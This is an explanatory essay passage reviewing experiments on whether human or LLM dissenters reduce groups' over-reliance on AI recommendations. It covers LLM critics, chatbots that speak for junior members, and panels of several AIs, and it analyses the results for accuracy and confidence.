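Both main explanations of polarization imply that dissent should reduce it. If groups become more extreme because members hear new reasons for the side they already favour, a dissenter can offer reasons for the other side. Suppose the AI gives the three managers three reasons to drop the supplier, and nobody mentions any to keep it. A critic could point out that the supplier holds spare stock nearby and that a replacement would need four months to start. The managers would then have two reasons to keep the supplier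 and three to drop it.

If groups become more extreme because members learn where others stand, an open dissenter should reduce the shift by showing that not everyone trusts the AI. A manager with private doubts also no longer has to speak first. Confidence should rise less too, because it comes partly from hearing others agree. A chatbot dissenter may have less effect than a colleague, since people may not care how they compare with a machine. It also has no vote, so it can change a majority decision only by persuading someone.

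How much an objection should count depends on why the critic made it. In the earlier example, the AI is right 70% of the time and a colleague's separate evidence is right 60% of the time. If her evidence contradicts the AI, the chance that the AI is right falls to 61%, so her sincere disagreement counts even before she explains it. A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against whatever the group or the AI favours, would have objected whether or not the AI was right, so the chance stays at 70% unless the advocate's arguments give a reason to change it.

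When an AI is right more than half the time, arguments against its recommendations improve decisions only if they are more convincing when the AI is wrong than when it is right. A critic who makes a group follow the AI less often by the same amount in both cases makes the group's decisions worse, just as an equal increase in reliance would improve them.

Research on human dissenters also favours sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate. According to Chiang and colleagues, the assigned advocates were less effective, probably because people struggle to argue creatively and persuasively for a view they don't hold. Advocates may also feel that they are risking their place in the group. Assigned advocates have still improved decisions in other studies, so they are probably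 better than no dissent.

A good reason to use a chatbot as the dissenter is that it has no standing in the group to lose. Chiang and colleagues also hoped that an LLM could present opposing views more genuinely than a person playing a role. That is doubtful, because a chatbot instructed to oppose the AI's recommendation will do so in every case, just as a person assigned to argue against it would.

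### An AI critic in four versions

Chiang and colleagues' 2024 experiment used the same kind of task as their 2023 one, in which groups followed wrong AI recommendations more often than individuals did. The task was completed by 350 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, in 120 groups that started with three members, though some lost one. For each defendant, members privately predicted whether the person would reoffend, saw the AI's prediction, discussed the case by text and then predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

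The researchers deliberately built a flawed AI by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes out of its training data. The AI was right for 66% of defendants overall, but for only 48% of those in the missing category. In the eight cases each group judged, two of which came from that category, it was right 56% of the time on average. The eight practice cases included nobody from the missing category, and the AI was right in six of them, so participants had reason to think it was more accurate than it was.

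The critic ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. It opposed either the AI's prediction or the majority position among the members' own first predictions. In the non-interactive versions, it posted three short objections at the start and then posted nothing more. In the interactive versions, it classified each message and replied only when a member argued for the position it had to oppose. A control condition had no critic.

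| Critic | Groups | Accuracy | Following right recommendations | Following wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, opposing the AI | 28 | Higher (*p* = 0.047) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Non-interactive, opposing the AI | 28 | No significant difference | Somewhat higher (*p* = 0.062) | No significant difference |
| Interactive, opposing the majority | 17 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
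| Non-interactive, opposing the majority | 23 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The table compares each version with the 24 control groups. Only the interactive critic that opposed the AI made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no outcome, one standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was probably no more than about 7 points.

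The evidence for this gain is weak because the table contains twelve comparisons and the reported *p*-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. If no critic had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05.

No version of the critic significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations, although over-reliance was a main reason for building it. Groups with interactive critics followed them somewhat less often than groups with non-interactive ones, but that difference wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.063). Most of the gain in accuracy came on the kinds of defendants included in the AI's training data. The improvement was unreliable on the kind missing from that data, where the AI was wrong most often. Chiang and colleagues note that the critic was given the AI's prediction but no information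 about its training, and suggest that such information might help groups spot the cases the AI can't handle.

Oddly, the non-interactive critic's objections to the AI seem to have made groups follow it more when it was right. Perhaps members answered three weak objections and became surer of the recommendation, much as participants in Heath and Gonzalez's research grew more confident by building a case for their own choice. But the result isn't significant, so it may be due to chance.

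Chiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why opposing the majority had no detectable effect. The LLM may have argued too poorly to change a majority's mind, and a challenge to people's own judgment may have discouraged them from talking. Groups with the interactive critic did write less when it opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI. The design may also have made an effect harder to detect, because when most members initially disagreed with the AI, a critic that opposed them was arguing for the AI and could have talked them out of a correct rejection.

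The chat logs show that some of the critics' comments were useful. One critic asked whether the AI was biased against Black defendants, which it was, and another corrected a member who had mistaken a 21-year-old for a juvenile. But critics also repeated themselves, replied late and asked for facts that nobody had. One participant complained about being asked to reconsider a man with 19 earlier crimes, and some groups decided to ignore the critic.

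Groups with the interactive critic that opposed the AI were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest of all the conditions. They wrote about 200 more words than control groups, and rated their teammates' information as less precise (3.94 out of 5, against 4.39) and less useful (3.82, against 4.41). Chiang and colleagues think that constant argument caused discomfort or discord. Members in all conditions rated the work as about equally demanding.

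### Chatbots that speak for a junior member

People who dissent at work may risk more than an awkward conversation. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people in South Korea into twelve groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, and the instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors an ambitious one. Each group did one task without AI and the other with a chatbot that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

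On seven-point scales, satisfaction with how the group decided rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the chatbot, and satisfaction with the decision itself rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Both increases were significant among seniors and among juniors. Members' sense that they could safely speak up rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but this increase was not significant. One junior said it helped to find that they weren't the only one with a different opinion. A senior said that the chatbot prompted some thought at first but that they increasingly ignored it.

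These are all effects on how people felt. Neither task had a right answer, so the researchers could not measure accuracy, and they did not ask how confident members were.

The same team also designed a way for the junior member to dissent anonymously. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that rewords a member's private messages and posts them as its own opinions. When it has no message to pass on, it posts a counterargument of its own, so the others can't tell which objections came from a colleague. The paper does not test the design on people.

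*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 96 people in 24 groups, using the same roles and similar tasks. Each group worked once without AI and once with one of two chatbots. One chatbot only made counterarguments, and the other could also pass on the junior's messages. Only the junior knew about the private channel.

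Counterarguments alone again improved the atmosphere and satisfaction, which supports the earlier result, although both come from the same team and nearly the same set-up. The private channel made juniors participate more in the discussion but feel less safe and less satisfied, which the researchers had not expected. About 80% of the decisions matched the seniors' preferences. The researchers' only objective measure was how much people wrote.

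Hiding the author may also make the dissent less useful. A junior's sincere doubt is evidence about the decision, as the 61% example shows, but the seniors see it among objections that a program would have posted anyway, so they have good reason to discount it. They would have less reason to discount an anonymous message that openly came from a member, but it would reveal that someone in a group of four disagrees.

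A chatbot can also help a discussion without opposing anyone. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that groups with an LLM facilitator chose the correct candidate 56.5% of the time, versus 32.6% for groups without one. Facilitators typically keep a discussion on course and draw out quiet members. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28. The gain is larger than any from the critics that Chiang and colleagues tested, which fits the older finding that groups often fail to use what their members know, but the tasks differ too much to compare the two approaches directly.

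### One person and a panel of AIs

Disagreement can also come from the AIs themselves. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba studied people working alone with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each of the 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing website, judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 6, read each AI's prediction and reasons, then answered and rated their confidence again. Every AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases.

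Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Larger panels did not consistently make people follow the AIs more.

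Agreement within the panel mattered far more than its size. The table covers panels of three, and its first four rows include only cases where a person's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right answer, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to a right answer, panel split | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, panel unanimous | 79% | 58% | 68% |
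| Switched to a wrong answer, panel split | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Change in confidence, panel unanimous | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Change in confidence, panel split | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 |

When one of the three AIs disagreed with the others, people were much less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but also much less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one. In the reoffending and dating tasks, the disagreement protected right answers a little more than it blocked corrections, while in the income task the reverse was true. People were no more accurate on these contested cases when the panel was split, and they were slightly less accurate in the income task. The disagreement mainly made people follow the advice less, as a critic who objects to everything does.

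When one of five AIs dissented, people's confidence did not rise, but it did not fall either. A three-to-two split significantly lowered confidence on the income and reoffending tasks and did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think a near-even split left people hesitant and confused.

The AIs' own predictions, not the researchers, determined whether a case was unanimous or split. The split cases may therefore have been harder, and people's reactions may partly reflect that difficulty rather than the disagreement.

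### How much a unanimous panel is worth

Three independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time would all agree in 37% of cases, and they would be right in 93% of those. The AIs on the panels were not independent, because the researchers had trained them all on data from the same 500 cases. Each AI was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the person in the case.

On the income task, people followed the majority 97% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 73% when it was split and 89% overall. These figures imply that the three AIs agreed in about two thirds of cases, which is more often than independent AIs with the same accuracy would. Each AI was right only 70% of the time, so much of the extra agreement must have been on shared mistakes. If the majority was right in a little over half of the split cases, unanimous panels were right roughly 80% of the time. They were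 worth listening to, but far less reliable than three independent AIs that agreed would be.

Participants seemed to treat agreement as a sign of correctness. One wrote that when the AI kept presenting views different from their own, the majority seemed more likely to be right. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style made no detectable difference to accuracy or reliance, which suggests that people were mostly not trying to fit in. One exception was income, where people who felt more pressure from the human-like panel switched to its answer more often.

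A group of managers sharing one AI is in a different position from a person consulting a panel of several AIs, although three managers who all agree with the AI may look like a unanimous panel. The person can see and count every opinion on the screen, including any that disagree. In a group, the AI's opinion appears on the screen once and then comes back through colleagues, mixed with what they know themselves, so it is harder to see how much the opinions overlap. The managers may also know things that no AI does, which would make their agreement worth more than a panel's. The panel experiment also had no discussion, so nobody had to defend an answer to colleagues or work with them afterwards.

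The panel results therefore can't show how a group would respond to one AI. They do suggest giving a team answers from several AIs instead of a single recommendation, so that members see any disagreement before they settle on a view. That would work best if the AIs were trained on different data, but none of these experiments tested this approach with a team.

### Confidence in wrong decisions

No experiment described here showed that dissent makes groups less confident in their wrong decisions. Lowering confidence equally in every decision would be only a partial success. In the managers' imaginary record, they are right 64% of the time and 80% confident. A critic who lowered their confidence to 70% in every case would cut their overconfidence from 16 points to 6, but they would be as sure of their mistakes as of their correct answers. A critic who left them 80% confident when right and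 60% confident when wrong would leave them about 9 points overconfident, but they could use their confidence to tell which decisions were worth checking.

Chiang and colleagues' 2024 experiment came closest to testing this in groups. The most accurate groups rated their performance lowest, which would be an improvement if they had been overconfident. But members gave one rating for all eight cases, so we can't tell whether they doubted the right ones. The difference in ratings was also significant only in comparison with groups whose non-interactive critic opposed the AI, not with groups that had no critic.

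Tsuchiya and Baba measured confidence before and after advice in every case, but they report it by how much the AIs agreed, not by whether the person's answer was right. Split panels were probably wrong more often than unanimous ones, so some of the lost confidence must have been in wrong answers, though some was presumably in right ones. All of the participants worked alone.

The Korean experiments hint at the opposite effect, because a critic left members more satisfied with their decisions. A group that has heard an objection and kept its choice may feel it has tested the choice properly, even if it barely considered the objection. If more satisfied members are also more confident, a routine critic could make a team surer of a wrong AI recommendation.
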